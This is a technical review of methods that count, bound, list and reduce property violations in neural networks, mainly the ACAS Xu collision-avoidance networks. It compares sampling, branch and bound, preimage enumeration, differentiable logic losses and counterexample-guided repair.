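Marzari and colleagues published intervals for 34 ACAS Xu networks and property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" (COC) never has the highest score. Each interval took about four hours. In this table, the rows give the first number in a network's name and the columns the second, and all figures are percentages of the input region:

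| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 0.45–5.01 | 1.06–4.81 | 1.23–4.21 | 0.74–3.43 | 1.67–4.10 | 1.01–3.59 | 2.35–5.22 | 1.77–4.68 | 0.18–2.77 |
| N3 | 1.62–4.98 | 0–2.50 | 0–2.54 | 0.26–3.08 | 0.92–3.60 | 1.71–4.48 | 0.14–2.64 | 0.75–3.28 | 2.11–5.20 |
| N4 | 0.33–3.04 | – | 1.30–3.61 | 0.79–3.57 | 0.71–4.03 | 1.65–4.72 | 1.67–4.33 | 1.68–4.17 | 0.10–2.61 |
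| N5 | 1.06–3.76 | 0.86–3.58 | – | 0.75–3.25 | 1.66–4.35 | 1.81–4.45 | 1.75–5.15 | 1.96–4.65 | 1.62–4.40 |

The list is meant to contain only networks that violate the property, but it mistakenly includes N3,3, for which a verifier proved the property in the same paper, and leaves out N5,3, which violates it. N3,3 has no violations and an interval from 0 to 2.54 per cent, while N3,2 has violations and an interval from 0 to 2.50 per cent, so the intervals are too similar to show which of the two networks is safe.

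The intervals can't be used to rank the networks either. The highest lower bound is 2.35 per cent, for N2,7, and the lowest upper bound is 2.50 per cent, for N3,2. All 34 intervals contain the range between these two values, so the networks could all have the same violation rate. Marzari and colleagues propose ranking networks as one of the main uses of the rate.

Most of the width comes from the upper bounds. CountingProVe computes them from the share of safe inputs, which is close to 100 per cent here, and the factor 2^−0.02 takes 1.4 percentage points off that share. Random errors in the medians probably account for about one more point. The upper bounds for property 3 are also loose. They range from 2.26 to 2.88 per cent on the five networks tested, although the property holds on all five and the true rate is zero. The lower bounds for property 2 are much closer to the true rates. For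 N5,8, the lower bound is 1.96 per cent and the exact rate is 2.20 per cent.

Plain sampling would have done better. The intervals are 2.83 points wide on average, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 13,000 random samples give an interval of that width with 99 per cent confidence. For ACAS Xu, CountingProVe used three million samples to compute a single median. Counting the violations among the samples for the first median would have given an interval about 0.19 points wide, one fifteenth as wide as the one for N2,7.

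CountingProVe has no clear advantage over sampling for rare violations. The error in its lower bound is proportional to the rate, but this is also roughly true of sampling if one replaces Hoeffding's inequality with exact binomial confidence limits, which are tighter for small rates. For N4,9, three million samples would contain about 4,500 violations, enough to determine the rate of 0.15 per cent to within about 0.006 percentage points. If violations are so rare that the samples contain none, CountingProVe has no median to use and cuts at random. Some of the 350 leaves will then probably contain no violations, and a single such leaf makes the lower bound zero.

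### Certain bounds from branch and bound

At every stage, the boxes that the exact algorithm has already decided give a lower and an upper bound for the violation rate. The program by Boetius and colleagues also splits boxes, but it reports these bounds as it runs. Both bounds hold with certainty, however early the program stops.

The program uses bound propagation to decide boxes, and always works next on the undecided boxes with the highest probability, because deciding those would narrow the bounds most. Suppose x1 in the small network has probability density 2x and x2 is uniform. After the first few cuts, two squares of equal area remain undecided along the boundary of the violating triangle. The lower right square has a probability of 10.9 per cent and the upper left one 7.8 per cent, so the program splits the lower right one first. It chooses which input to cut by quickly estimating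 how much each possible cut would improve the bounds.

The program can handle unbounded inputs. If an input can take any value from 0 upwards, the program splits its range at 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, until the part above the last split is too improbable to matter.

Three ACAS Xu networks allow a comparison on property 2, again in per cent:

| Network | CountingProVe, about 4 hours | Branch and bound, 10 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour | Exact rate |
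|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.30–3.61 | 0.17–2.92 | 0.61–2.26 | 1.12–1.75 | 1.43 |
| N4,9 | 0.10–2.61 | 0.00–3.31 | 0.00–1.55 | 0.08–0.29 | 0.15 |
| N5,8 | 1.96–4.65 | 0.90–4.13 | 1.55–3.10 | 1.97–2.57 | 2.20 |

After one minute, branch and bound gives narrower intervals than CountingProVe, and they hold with certainty. Branch and bound also ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, whereas CountingProVe used one. CountingProVe's lower bounds are tighter, however, and branch and bound needs about an hour to come close to them. By then its intervals for the three networks no longer overlap, which shows that N4,9 has the lowest violation rate and N5,8 the highest.

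For N4,3 and N5,8, sixty times as much computing made the interval between the branch-and-bound bounds only about 2.6 times narrower. This fits the growth in boxes seen with the exact algorithm. With five inputs, halving the undecided volume takes about 16 times as many boxes, so 60 times as many should narrow the interval by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8. With random sampling, 60 times as many samples narrow the interval by a factor of almost 8. Sampling is therefore better for a precise estimate when a small chance of error is acceptable. Branch and bound is better when the bounds must be certain, and a lower bound above zero also proves that the property fails.

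There are two reservations about the word "certain". The program adds up many probabilities, and Boetius and colleagues say they do not account for rounding errors in doing so. The paper also contains a mistake in its definition of a violation of property 2. With COC as the first score, an input counts as a violation if

max(score 1, …, score 5) − score 1 < 0.

No input can satisfy this condition, because the maximum includes score 1, so the difference is never below zero. For the scores 30, 5, 22, 12 and 26, COC (score 1) has the highest score, but the formula gives 30 − 30 = 0. The maximum should start at score 2, which gives 26 − 30 = −4 and identifies the violation. The experiments presumably used the correct version, since the printed one would make every violation rate zero.

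#### Robustness and fairness

The same program can measure how often a network's advisory changes near a given input. For local robustness, the violation rate is the combined probability of all advisories other than the original one. Boetius and colleagues chose 25 random encounters for N1,1 and let the intruder's distance and direction each vary by up to 5 per cent of their full range. They then bounded the probability of each of the five advisories, giving 125 problems, which took 21 seconds on average and 209 seconds at most. An earlier program, SpaceScanner, averaged 33 minutes on faster hardware, but on different encounters.

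Some properties compare several probabilities. One fairness criterion, demographic parity, can require that a network approves people from a disadvantaged group at least 80 per cent as often as people from an advantaged group. No single person's data can violate this, so there is no violation rate, but bounds on the two approval rates can still show whether the criterion holds. Suppose the disadvantaged group's rate lies between 40 and 44 per cent and the advantaged group's between 50 and 52. The ratio is then between 40/52 ≈ 0.77 and 44/50 = 0.88, so the criterion may or may not hold. If further splitting raises the disadvantaged group's lower bound to 42 per cent, the ratio is at least 42/52 ≈ 0.81 and the criterion holds.

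On US census data, the program decided this question in less than 30 minutes for networks with up to seven input variables, but did not finish within an hour for eight. With four variables, it took about as long for a network with 10,000 neurons as for one with ten. Boetius and colleagues suggest that the larger networks may not have had a more complicated boundary between the two decisions, since the extra neurons did not improve their predictions.

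### Choosing better cuts

Cutting every box in half takes no account of where the boundary between safe and violating inputs is. Suppose the small network must output at most 0.4, so that inputs violate the property when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.4. If the unit square is cut at x1 = 0.5, both halves contain safe and violating inputs, so neither can be classified as entirely safe or entirely violating. Cutting at x1 = 0.4 instead gives a left box that contains only safe inputs and covers 40 per cent of the square.

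Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to find such cuts. Their program draws points from the most probable undecided box and tends to keep those whose outputs are near the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree to these points, repeatedly cutting the box so that the outputs within each side are as similar as possible. The final bounds are still certain because the samples only determine where to cut, and bound propagation checks the resulting boxes.

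The team tested the method on nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. Its intervals for the probability of a safe output were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide, compared with 4.6 to 12.0 for an earlier tool, ProbStar. It was also faster on all nine, taking between 47 and 386 seconds. The intervals were narrower because the method found more of the safe inputs. ProbStar found more of the unsafe inputs on eight of the nine networks, and on N1,6 it proved an unsafe probability of at least 0.28 per cent, while the new method found no unsafe inputs. Both tools' bounds are valid, so combining them gives the best result.

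The paper mislabels these figures as violation rates for property 2. It counts an output as unsafe when COC has the lowest score, which means that the network recommends COC, as it should when the intruder is far away and slow. An output violates property 2 in the opposite case, when COC has the highest score.

Li and colleagues also report a large advantage over branch and bound, which did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. But they tested a version that always cuts the longest side of a box. Boetius and colleagues had found that estimating the benefit of each cut works better in practice, and used that method for their own results. The comparison shows that well-chosen cuts help, but not that regression trees choose them better than Boetius and colleagues' method does.

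Networks with more inputs are still a problem for the new method. On nine-input networks that control a simulated rocket landing, its intervals were 8 to 65 percentage points wide.

Boetius and colleagues consider splitting on ReLUs instead of inputs promising for probabilities too, but they note that the resulting pieces of the input region are no longer boxes, and computing the probability of an irregular piece takes a lot of computation. *BaB-prob* (2025) presents a branch-and-bound method that splits on preactivations, the values that enter the activation functions.

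### When the input distribution is uncertain

All of these methods need a known input distribution, which is often unavailable. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes how to compute bounds from partial knowledge of the distribution. An interval belief structure assigns probabilities to intervals without specifying how the probability is spread within them. For example, an input might have a 30 per cent chance of lying between 0.6 and 0.8. A copula describes how inputs depend on one another, and an imprecise copula gives only limits on that dependence. The method passes this information through the network's layers to obtain a similar description of the outputs.

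Suppose the result for one output is a 50 per cent chance of a value between 0 and 0.2, a 30 per cent chance of one between 0.1 and 0.6, and a 20 per cent chance of one between 0.6 and 1. If the property requires an output of at most 0.5, every value in the first interval satisfies it, every value in the third violates it, and values in the second could do either, so the chance of a violation is between 20 and 50 per cent. More computation cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from partial knowledge of the inputs, because different input distributions that fit this knowledge can have different violation probabilities. The method has no implementation yet, so the width of its bounds for networks such as those of ACAS Xu is unknown.

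## Listing the inputs that violate a property

ACAS Xu network N5,8 has a violation rate of 2.2 per cent for property 2, but engineers need a list of the violating regions to see which encounters cause the violations. Developers can draw new training examples from the list, and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a training loop that lists regions in this way. A running system can also use the list to avoid a dangerous region, or to switch to a backup controller before reaching it. The system can check a single input by running the network and looking at the output, but by then it is already in that situation.

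These uses need different lists. If a system relies on the list to avoid violations, a missing region is dangerous, while a region listed by mistake only makes the system avoid some inputs unnecessarily. A list used for training can omit some regions, as long as the inputs on it violate the property.

### The AllDNN-Verification problem

Marzari and colleagues gave the name AllDNN-Verification to the problem of finding the whole set instead of its size. For a network N, a precondition P and a set Y of outputs, the answer is

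Γ = {x : P(x) and N(x) is in Y}.

Γ is the set of violating inputs, as before, if Y contains the forbidden outputs, and the set of safe inputs if Y contains the allowed ones. Γ is called the preimage of Y, and other researchers studied the same problem under that name, also in 2023. Knowing Γ exactly is enough to compute the violation rate, so finding Γ is at least as hard as computing that rate exactly.

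For the small network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) on the unit square, with an output limit of 0.5, the inputs that violate the property form a single triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). The inequalities x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 > 1.5 describe this triangle. A shape with flat sides like this one, in any number of dimensions, is called a polytope.

### Following the linear pieces

A ReLU network is linear wherever none of its ReLUs changes state, so the input region divides into polytopes with one linear function on each. Within one piece, "the output is above 0.5" is just another linear inequality, so the violating part of the piece is easy to write down. The hard part is visiting every piece. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, give a method for a network with one hidden layer:

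1. Run the network on any input in the region and write 1 for each active ReLU and 0 for each inactive one. This string of bits identifies the piece.
2. Flip one bit and use a linear program to check whether any input in the region fits the new string. If one does, the new string is a neighbouring piece, which joins a queue.
3. Do the same for the other bits, then take the next piece from the queue. Stop when the queue is empty.

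On the small network, the search might start at (0.2, 0.3), where the only ReLU is inactive. The output is 0 throughout this piece, so it contains no violations. Flipping the bit gives the piece where x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and the output is x1 + x2 − 1. Adding the condition that the output exceeds 0.5 gives the triangle. The network has no other bits to flip, so the search ends.

The search reaches every piece, because a straight line from the starting point to any other point stays inside the box and enters a neighbouring piece each time it crosses a boundary. If the line passes through a corner where several boundaries meet, moving it slightly avoids the corner.

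In a deeper network, flipping a ReLU in an early layer also changes the inequalities for the later layers. Xu and colleagues therefore find the pieces created by the first layer, then divide each piece using the second layer, and so on. In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2020) instead work out which later bits change when the search crosses a boundary.

Apart from rounding errors, a finished search lists every violation and nothing else. If the search stops early, the regions found so far are still correct. A network usually has far fewer pieces than the theoretical maximum. An example network in the extended version, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022), has two inputs and 20 ReLUs, which allow about a million combinations of states, but it has only 166 pieces. However, a network with a few hundred ReLUs can have 100,000 to a million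 pieces in one input region.

Xu and colleagues tested all 45 ACAS Xu networks on properties 2, 3 and 4. On the networks that violate property 3 or 4, the first piece visited already contained a violation. For property 2, finding a violation took up to 10,000 pieces on most of the violating networks. These are the numbers of pieces visited to find one violation, not the numbers of pieces that contain violations. Vincent and Schwager's method found unsafe ACAS Xu inputs many times faster than the fastest earlier exact method, but took about twice as long when there were none. This is expected, because their search can stop at the first violation but must visit every piece to prove safety.

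### Exact lists from star sets

Most other exact methods pass the whole input region through the network one layer at a time. The verifier NNV, from Vanderbilt University, does this with star sets. A star set consists of a centre, some directions, and linear limits on how far one can move from the centre in those directions. The unit square is a star set with centre (0.5, 0.5):

x1 = 0.5 + 0.5a, x2 = 0.5 + 0.5b, with a and b between −1 and 1.

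The ReLU in the small network receives x1 + x2 − 1 = 0.5a + 0.5b, which can be positive or negative, so the method splits the set in two. Where a + b ≤ 0, the output is 0. Where a + b ≥ 0, the output is 0.5a + 0.5b, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 if a + b > 1. Since a and b also describe the input, this condition means x1 + x2 > 1.5, which defines the same triangle as before.

NNV can therefore construct the complete set of counterexamples, as Ladner and colleagues note, and its exact analysis gives the same guarantee as a finished search through the pieces. But layer-by-layer methods must keep all the intermediate sets in memory and have no usable list until they finish.

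How long this takes depends heavily on the input region. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports that NNV's exact method was efficient on ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4 but failed to complete other tests. Properties 1 and 2 have a much larger input region, which contains many more linear pieces. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023), an exact star-set analysis of property 2 exceeded the limit of 48 hours per experiment on three networks.

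### Inner and outer approximations

A sound approximation stands in for the exact set of violating inputs and can err in only one direction. An inner approximation contains only violating inputs but may miss some, while an outer approximation contains all of them but may include safe inputs. Outer approximations suit systems that have to avoid violations, and inner approximations suit training.

Bound propagation with straight lines can produce both the outer and the inner approximation. On the unit square, the ReLU in the small network receives a value z = x1 + x2 − 1 between −1 and 1. In this range, ReLU(z) lies between the lower line z and the upper line (z + 1)/2. An input can violate the property only if the upper line exceeds 0.5, which means x1 + x2 > 1. This outer approximation covers half the square, four times the area of the true triangle. An input certainly violates the property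 if the lower line exceeds 0.5, which means x1 + x2 > 1.5. This inner approximation is exact here, but it would be empty if the lower line were the constant 0, which is also valid.

Splitting the region improves the approximations. If we cut the square at x1 = 0.5, the upper line for the left half never exceeds 0.5, so the outer approximation excludes that half. In the right half, the upper line becomes (z + 0.5)/1.5, and the condition tightens to x1 + x2 > 1.25. This cut reduces the outer approximation from half the square to a quarter.

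CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, similarly tightens an enclosure of the unsafe inputs over repeated steps. PREMAP combines inner and outer approximations to decide where to split. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) describes PREMAP's goal as a set of non-overlapping polytopes that lie inside the preimage and cover at least a chosen share of it. Every point in the polytopes is certain to be in the preimage, but the coverage is an estimate because PREMAP uses random samples to measure the preimage's total volume.

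### What a list of boxes costs

Many programs list boxes instead of general polytopes. A box is easy to read because it gives a lower and an upper limit for each input, and testing whether a point lies inside takes two comparisons per input. A polytope from a network with 300 ReLUs can have hundreds of sides, each a condition on all the inputs.

The drawback is that boxes fit slanted boundaries badly. Repeatedly halving the unit square, as in the exact count, produces one square of side 0.25 inside the violating triangle, then two of side 0.125, then four of side 0.0625, and so on. After n rounds there are 2^n − 1 boxes, and they miss a share of 2^−n:

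| Rounds | Boxes | Share of the triangle covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 15 | 93.75% |
| 7 | 127 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.9% |

Halving covers m/(m + 1) of this triangle with m boxes, which is the most that any m boxes can cover, even if they can overlap and have any proportions.

The problem gets much worse with more inputs. With d inputs, the corresponding shape is a corner of the unit cube cut off by a slanted plane, and the largest box that fits inside covers d!/d^d of it, which is 50 per cent for two inputs, 3.8 per cent for five and 0.04 per cent for ten. Halving the uncovered share roughly doubles the number of boxes with two inputs, but multiplies it by about 16 with five. Raising the coverage from 50 to 99.2 per cent takes six halvings, which lengthen the list from 1 box to 127 with two inputs, but make it roughly 17 million (16^6) times as long with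 five.

### ε-ProVe

Marzari and colleagues designed ε-ProVe to list boxes quickly by accepting a small chance of error. The program draws 3,500 random inputs from a box and runs the network on each. If all are safe, it lists the box as safe, and if all violate the property, it lists the box as unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box and tests the parts, and it stops splitting when they reach a minimum size.

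The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks, which works here like the earlier rule for random samples without violations. If at least 99.5 per cent of a box must be safe, 1,379 samples bring the chance of wrongly listing that box below 0.1 per cent. For a list of 10,000 boxes, the same confidence in the whole list requires about 3,200 samples per box. A box listed as safe may still contain points that violate the property, but with 99.9 per cent confidence they make up at most 0.5 per cent of any box on the list.

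Marzari and colleagues checked this on a network with two inputs by running a separate counting program on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had listed as safe. Only two boxes contained violations, which took up 0.03 per cent of the volume of one box and 0.05 per cent of the other.

The program also misses some safe inputs, as a comparison with exact counts or a million random samples shows:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Safe boxes | Share listed as safe | Share actually safe | Time |
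|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test network | 2 | 64 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu N2,1, property 2 | 5 | 300 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |
| ACAS Xu N4,9, property 2 | 5 | 300 | 601 | 99.62% | 99.85% | 4.3 s |
| ACAS Xu N5,8, property 2 | 5 | 300 | 2,357 | 95.15% | 97.74% | 27.5 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 128 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |

These lists look nearly complete, but they are less precise about the violations. On N2,1, the program leaves 2.53 per cent of the region off the safe list, while violations take up only about 0.75 per cent. A system that avoided everything off the list would avoid more than three times as much of the region as necessary. The allowed error is also large compared with some violation rates. On N4,9, violations take up 0.15 per cent of the region, so a list that declared the entire region safe would still be within the permitted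 0.5 per cent. The error limit alone doesn't rule out this mistake, though the samples would probably reveal it.

The choice of cuts affects the length of the list. On N2,1, cutting a randomly chosen input at the mean of the safe samples produced 31,515 boxes in five minutes. Choosing the cut that best separated safe samples from violations gave the 2,462 boxes in the table.

If every input ranges from 0 to 1, boxes with sides of at least kε can fill the safe set exactly, and ε-ProVe splits down to sides of ε, then the list is proven to cover at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the safe set, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, that is 64 per cent with two inputs, 33 per cent with five and less than 1 per cent with 22.

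But the theorem also requires R > 1 − ε^d, because the samples can miss a safe area that takes up less than 1 − R of a mostly violating box. With five inputs and R = 99.5 per cent, ε must be above 0.34. The guarantee is above zero only if k is at least 3, so the safe boxes would need sides longer than 1, which exceeds the whole input range. The theorem therefore guarantees no coverage for ACAS Xu at this setting, and the evidence for good coverage comes from the measurements.

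### Learning the boxes from samples

RF-ProVe, the method in the 2026 paper, is designed to produce shorter lists. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them, then trains many small decision trees on the labeled inputs. Each tree repeatedly splits the region at a value of one input variable, up to five levels deep, to separate inputs with the target output from the rest. The final pieces are boxes, and a box becomes a candidate if all the training points in it have the target output.

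Because a candidate box may contain few training points, RF-ProVe generally draws 1,379 new samples from it and discards the box if any sample has the wrong output. In a simulated spacecraft landing task, omitting this test raised the share of wrong points from 0.3 to 3.54 per cent and the number of boxes from 42 to 190. RF-ProVe also removes boxes that lie inside others, and stops when fresh samples show that the list covers enough of the preimage.

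Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with three other methods. The target in each task was a particular choice of action by the network, but the same calculation would list violations:

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Wrong points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS) | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
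| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole (Cartpole) | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft (Lunarlander) | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Rejoining a formation (Dubinsrejoin) | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
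| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe's lists were the shortest or tied for shortest on every task, and on the last task it was the only method to reach the target of 90 per cent coverage. ε-ProVe was faster on two tasks. PREMAP took longer than both, but it is the only approximate method whose lists are certain to contain no wrong points. The paper says that all four methods return boxes. That can hardly be true of the exact method, because a finite number of boxes can't exactly fill a region with slanted sides.

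RF-ProVe's stated confidence of 99.9 per cent applies to each box separately. If a thousand candidate boxes each fell just short of the required 99.5 per cent purity, about one would pass the test on average. Being 99.9 per cent confident in all thousand at once would take 2,757 samples per box instead of 1,379.

The coverage theorem for RF-ProVe doesn't apply to these experiments either. At the settings used, it requires more than 1.4 million training points even for two inputs, but the trees were trained on 20,000. The coverage figures in the table are therefore estimates from samples. In a test on synthetic data with up to 30 inputs, RF-ProVe covered more than 75 per cent of the target region, and the number of boxes grew only slowly with the number of inputs. Lists this short are possible only when a few boxes fit the region well, and the cut-off corner is an example where they don't.

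## Training that lowers the number of violations

A developer who knows that a network violates a property will usually want to retrain it. Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change a number called the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. A count of violations cannot serve as the loss because a small change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged.

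Training can't use the number of violations directly as a loss, because its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Suppose the small network computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + b), where the bias b is currently −1, and its output must be at most 0.5 on the unit square. The input (0.9, 0.8) gives 0.7, which is one violation. Lowering b to −1.01 reduces the output to 0.69, but the count stays at 1 until b reaches −1.2, where it drops to 0. The gradient is zero on both sides of that jump, so it gives no direction for changing b. A verifier's answer has the same problem, since it stays at sat until b reaches −1.5. The violation rate by volume does fall smoothly, as (1.5 + b)²/2, but computing it takes hours for a network like those of ACAS Xu, and an estimate from samples is again a count.

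The usual solution is to replace the count with a penalty that measures how far the output exceeds the limit:

penalty = max(0, N(x) − 0.5).

At (0.9, 0.8) the penalty is 0.2. It falls by 0.01 when b falls by 0.01, and it reaches zero when the violation disappears. But the penalty measures the size of violations, not their number, so training can lower the penalty while the number of violations rises. For example, ten inputs that each exceed the limit by 0.01 have a total penalty of 0.1, half that of the single input above.

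### Turning a logical formula into a loss

Most properties combine several comparisons with "and" and "or". DL2, which Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues introduced in 2019, automatically translates such properties into a loss. The comparison a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication, so the loss for an "or" is zero when at least one alternative holds. DL2 has no separate operation for "not". As *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains, it instead negates the comparisons themselves, so "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "a > b".

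ACAS Xu property 2 is an "or" of four comparisons, so it holds if any other advisory scores at least as high as "clear of conflict" (COC). In the earlier example, COC scores 30 and the others score 5, 22, 12 and 26, so COC exceeds them by 25, 8, 18 and 4. DL2 multiplies these differences to get a loss of 14,400, although lowering the COC score by 4 would remove the violation. The loss is zero exactly when the property holds, but its size is hard to interpret.

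Training then minimises the ordinary loss, which measures prediction errors, plus a multiple of the property loss at the worst input that PGD can find in the region. With DL2's penalty, this search can get stuck. In the small network, the input (0.6, 0.6) gives an output of 0.2, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero and PGD does not move. If it followed the gradient of the output instead, it would reach a violation at (0.8, 0.8). A loss that can go below zero, such as N(x) − 0.5, avoids this problem. Its value at (0.6, 0.6) is −0.3, and its gradient still gives PGD a direction towards a violation.

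Two later kinds of loss go below zero in this way. One comes from Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for conditions that unfold over time. The other is Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which also changes how "and" and "or" work. The obvious translation of "and" is the maximum, since all conditions hold when the worst one does. But then only the worst condition affects the gradient. QLL uses a smooth substitute:

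a and b → (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)).

Suppose two conditions fail by 0.2 and 0.1. The maximum is 0.2, and the second condition has no influence on it. With p = 5, the QLL value is about 0.29, and 62 per cent of the gradient goes to the first condition and 38 per cent to the second. A larger p brings the QLL value closer to the maximum.

Smoothing can make a violated formula appear to hold. For "or" with two conditions, the smoothed version underestimates the minimum by up to log(2)/p. If both conditions fail by 0.1 and p is 5, the result is about −0.04, although a negative value is supposed to mean that the formula holds.

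Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained image classifiers with these losses and with several fuzzy logics, which use truth values between 0 and 1. They then attacked each network with a form of PGD and ran the verifier Marabou on a sample of test images, with a limit of 30 seconds each. These are their results for local robustness on handwritten digits with an allowed change of 0.2 per pixel, as averages over five training runs:

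| Loss used in training | Accuracy | Attack found no counterexample | Verifier proved the property | Verifier undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

Marabou found counterexamples for 99.6 per cent of the images it checked on the network trained with Gödel logic. This makes the network one of the worst in the table, although it looks the most robust under attack. The attack probably missed counterexamples because it followed a loss with poor gradients. Gödel logic uses plain minimum and maximum, and its gradients can vanish once a condition holds.

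QLL gave by far the most proofs here, though the share varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. It also did well on photographs of clothing, where the property forbids scoring any footwear above the correct garment, or any garment above the correct footwear. Marabou proved this for 87.2 per cent of images with QLL, 31.0 per cent with DL2 and 19.0 per cent with ordinary training. On a third task, the network had to recognise the visible faces of a die without reporting two opposite faces together. The shares were 14.7 per cent for QLL, 10.6 for STL, 6.2 for ordinary training and 3.2 for DL2, but with standard deviations of up to 10 points, they are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

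QLL tied with STL at 93.4 per cent on the simplest property, which requires the correct class to score above a fixed threshold, although Flinkow and colleagues claim that QLL beat every competitor on every property. This property has no "and" or "or", so the two losses are the same. DL2 uses the same loss except that it stops at zero, and it reached only 24.2 per cent. Letting the loss go below zero therefore seems to matter a great deal, at least on this property.

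None of these losses guarantees anything when training stops. Fischer and colleagues proved that the DL2 loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that in practice the loss never reaches exactly zero, and that the theorem doesn't give a small positive loss any meaning. For QLL, they prove that each value of the loss matches a degree of satisfaction, but only for formulas without "for all". Training also computes the loss at a limited number of inputs, so even a loss of zero at all of them would leave the rest of the region unchecked.

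### Subtracting a sampled violation rate from the reward

Reinforcement learning can use a violation count without replacing it with a smooth penalty. A network, called the policy, chooses actions and receives rewards, and the algorithm makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely. The algorithm needs only the reward's value, not its gradient, so the reward can contain a step function such as a violation count.

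The usual way to teach a robot to avoid obstacles is to subtract a fixed cost for each collision. The robot then has to collide many times to learn where the danger is. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, instead subtract an estimate of the violation rate around the robot's current state. One of their properties says that if the laser reading straight ahead is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the robot must not drive forward, whatever the other readings and wherever the goal is. The penalty comes from four steps:

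1. Find the properties whose input region contains the robot's current state.
2. Draw a fixed number of random inputs from each of these regions.
3. Run the policy on them and count how often it chooses the forbidden action.
4. Divide the count by the number of inputs and subtract the result from the reward.

For example, if the policy would drive forward on 81 of 100 sampled inputs, the penalty is 0.81. Hand-written properties do not cover every dangerous situation, so the program also creates a new property after each unsafe step. This property covers a small box around the state and forbids the action the robot just took.

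Marchesini and colleagues compared the estimate with the results of ProVe, the earlier counting tool, on ten policies saved during training. ProVe gave an average violation rate of 76.53 per cent over three properties and took 2 minutes 37 seconds. With 100 samples, the estimate was 76.00 per cent and took 0.05 seconds. With 10,000 samples, it was 76.17 per cent, 0.36 points below ProVe's figure. Sampling error should be only about 0.1 points with that many samples, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from ProVe, which overestimates the unsafe part of a region.

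The penalty made the robots safer. In a new test environment, policies trained with it reached 7.7 goals on average, with a collision cost of 17.9. Policies trained with an ordinary collision penalty reached 6.4 goals with a collision cost of 25.5, and those trained without a penalty reached 10.0 goals with a collision cost of 52.0.

The finished policies still violated the properties. Marchesini and colleagues ran ProVe on them after training and added up the results for the three properties. With moving obstacles, the total was 0.31 for the sampled penalty, 0.44 for the collision penalty and 1.0 without a penalty. With fixed obstacles, the totals were much closer, at 1.11, 1.21 and 1.24 respectively. They acknowledge that the method comes with no guarantee. The formal check measures the remaining violations but doesn't remove them.

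### Repairing a network one counterexample at a time

Random samples rarely hit small violating regions, so counterexample-guided repair searches for a violation, adds it to the training loss, retrains the network and searches again. If a verifier eventually proves that no violation remains, the network satisfies the property.

SpecRepair (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) starts by writing the property as a function that is negative exactly when an input violates it. For property 2, this function is the highest of the four other scores minus the COC score. An optimisation program then searches the region for the input with the lowest value, because Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that severe counterexamples lead to more successful repairs than the first ones the program finds.

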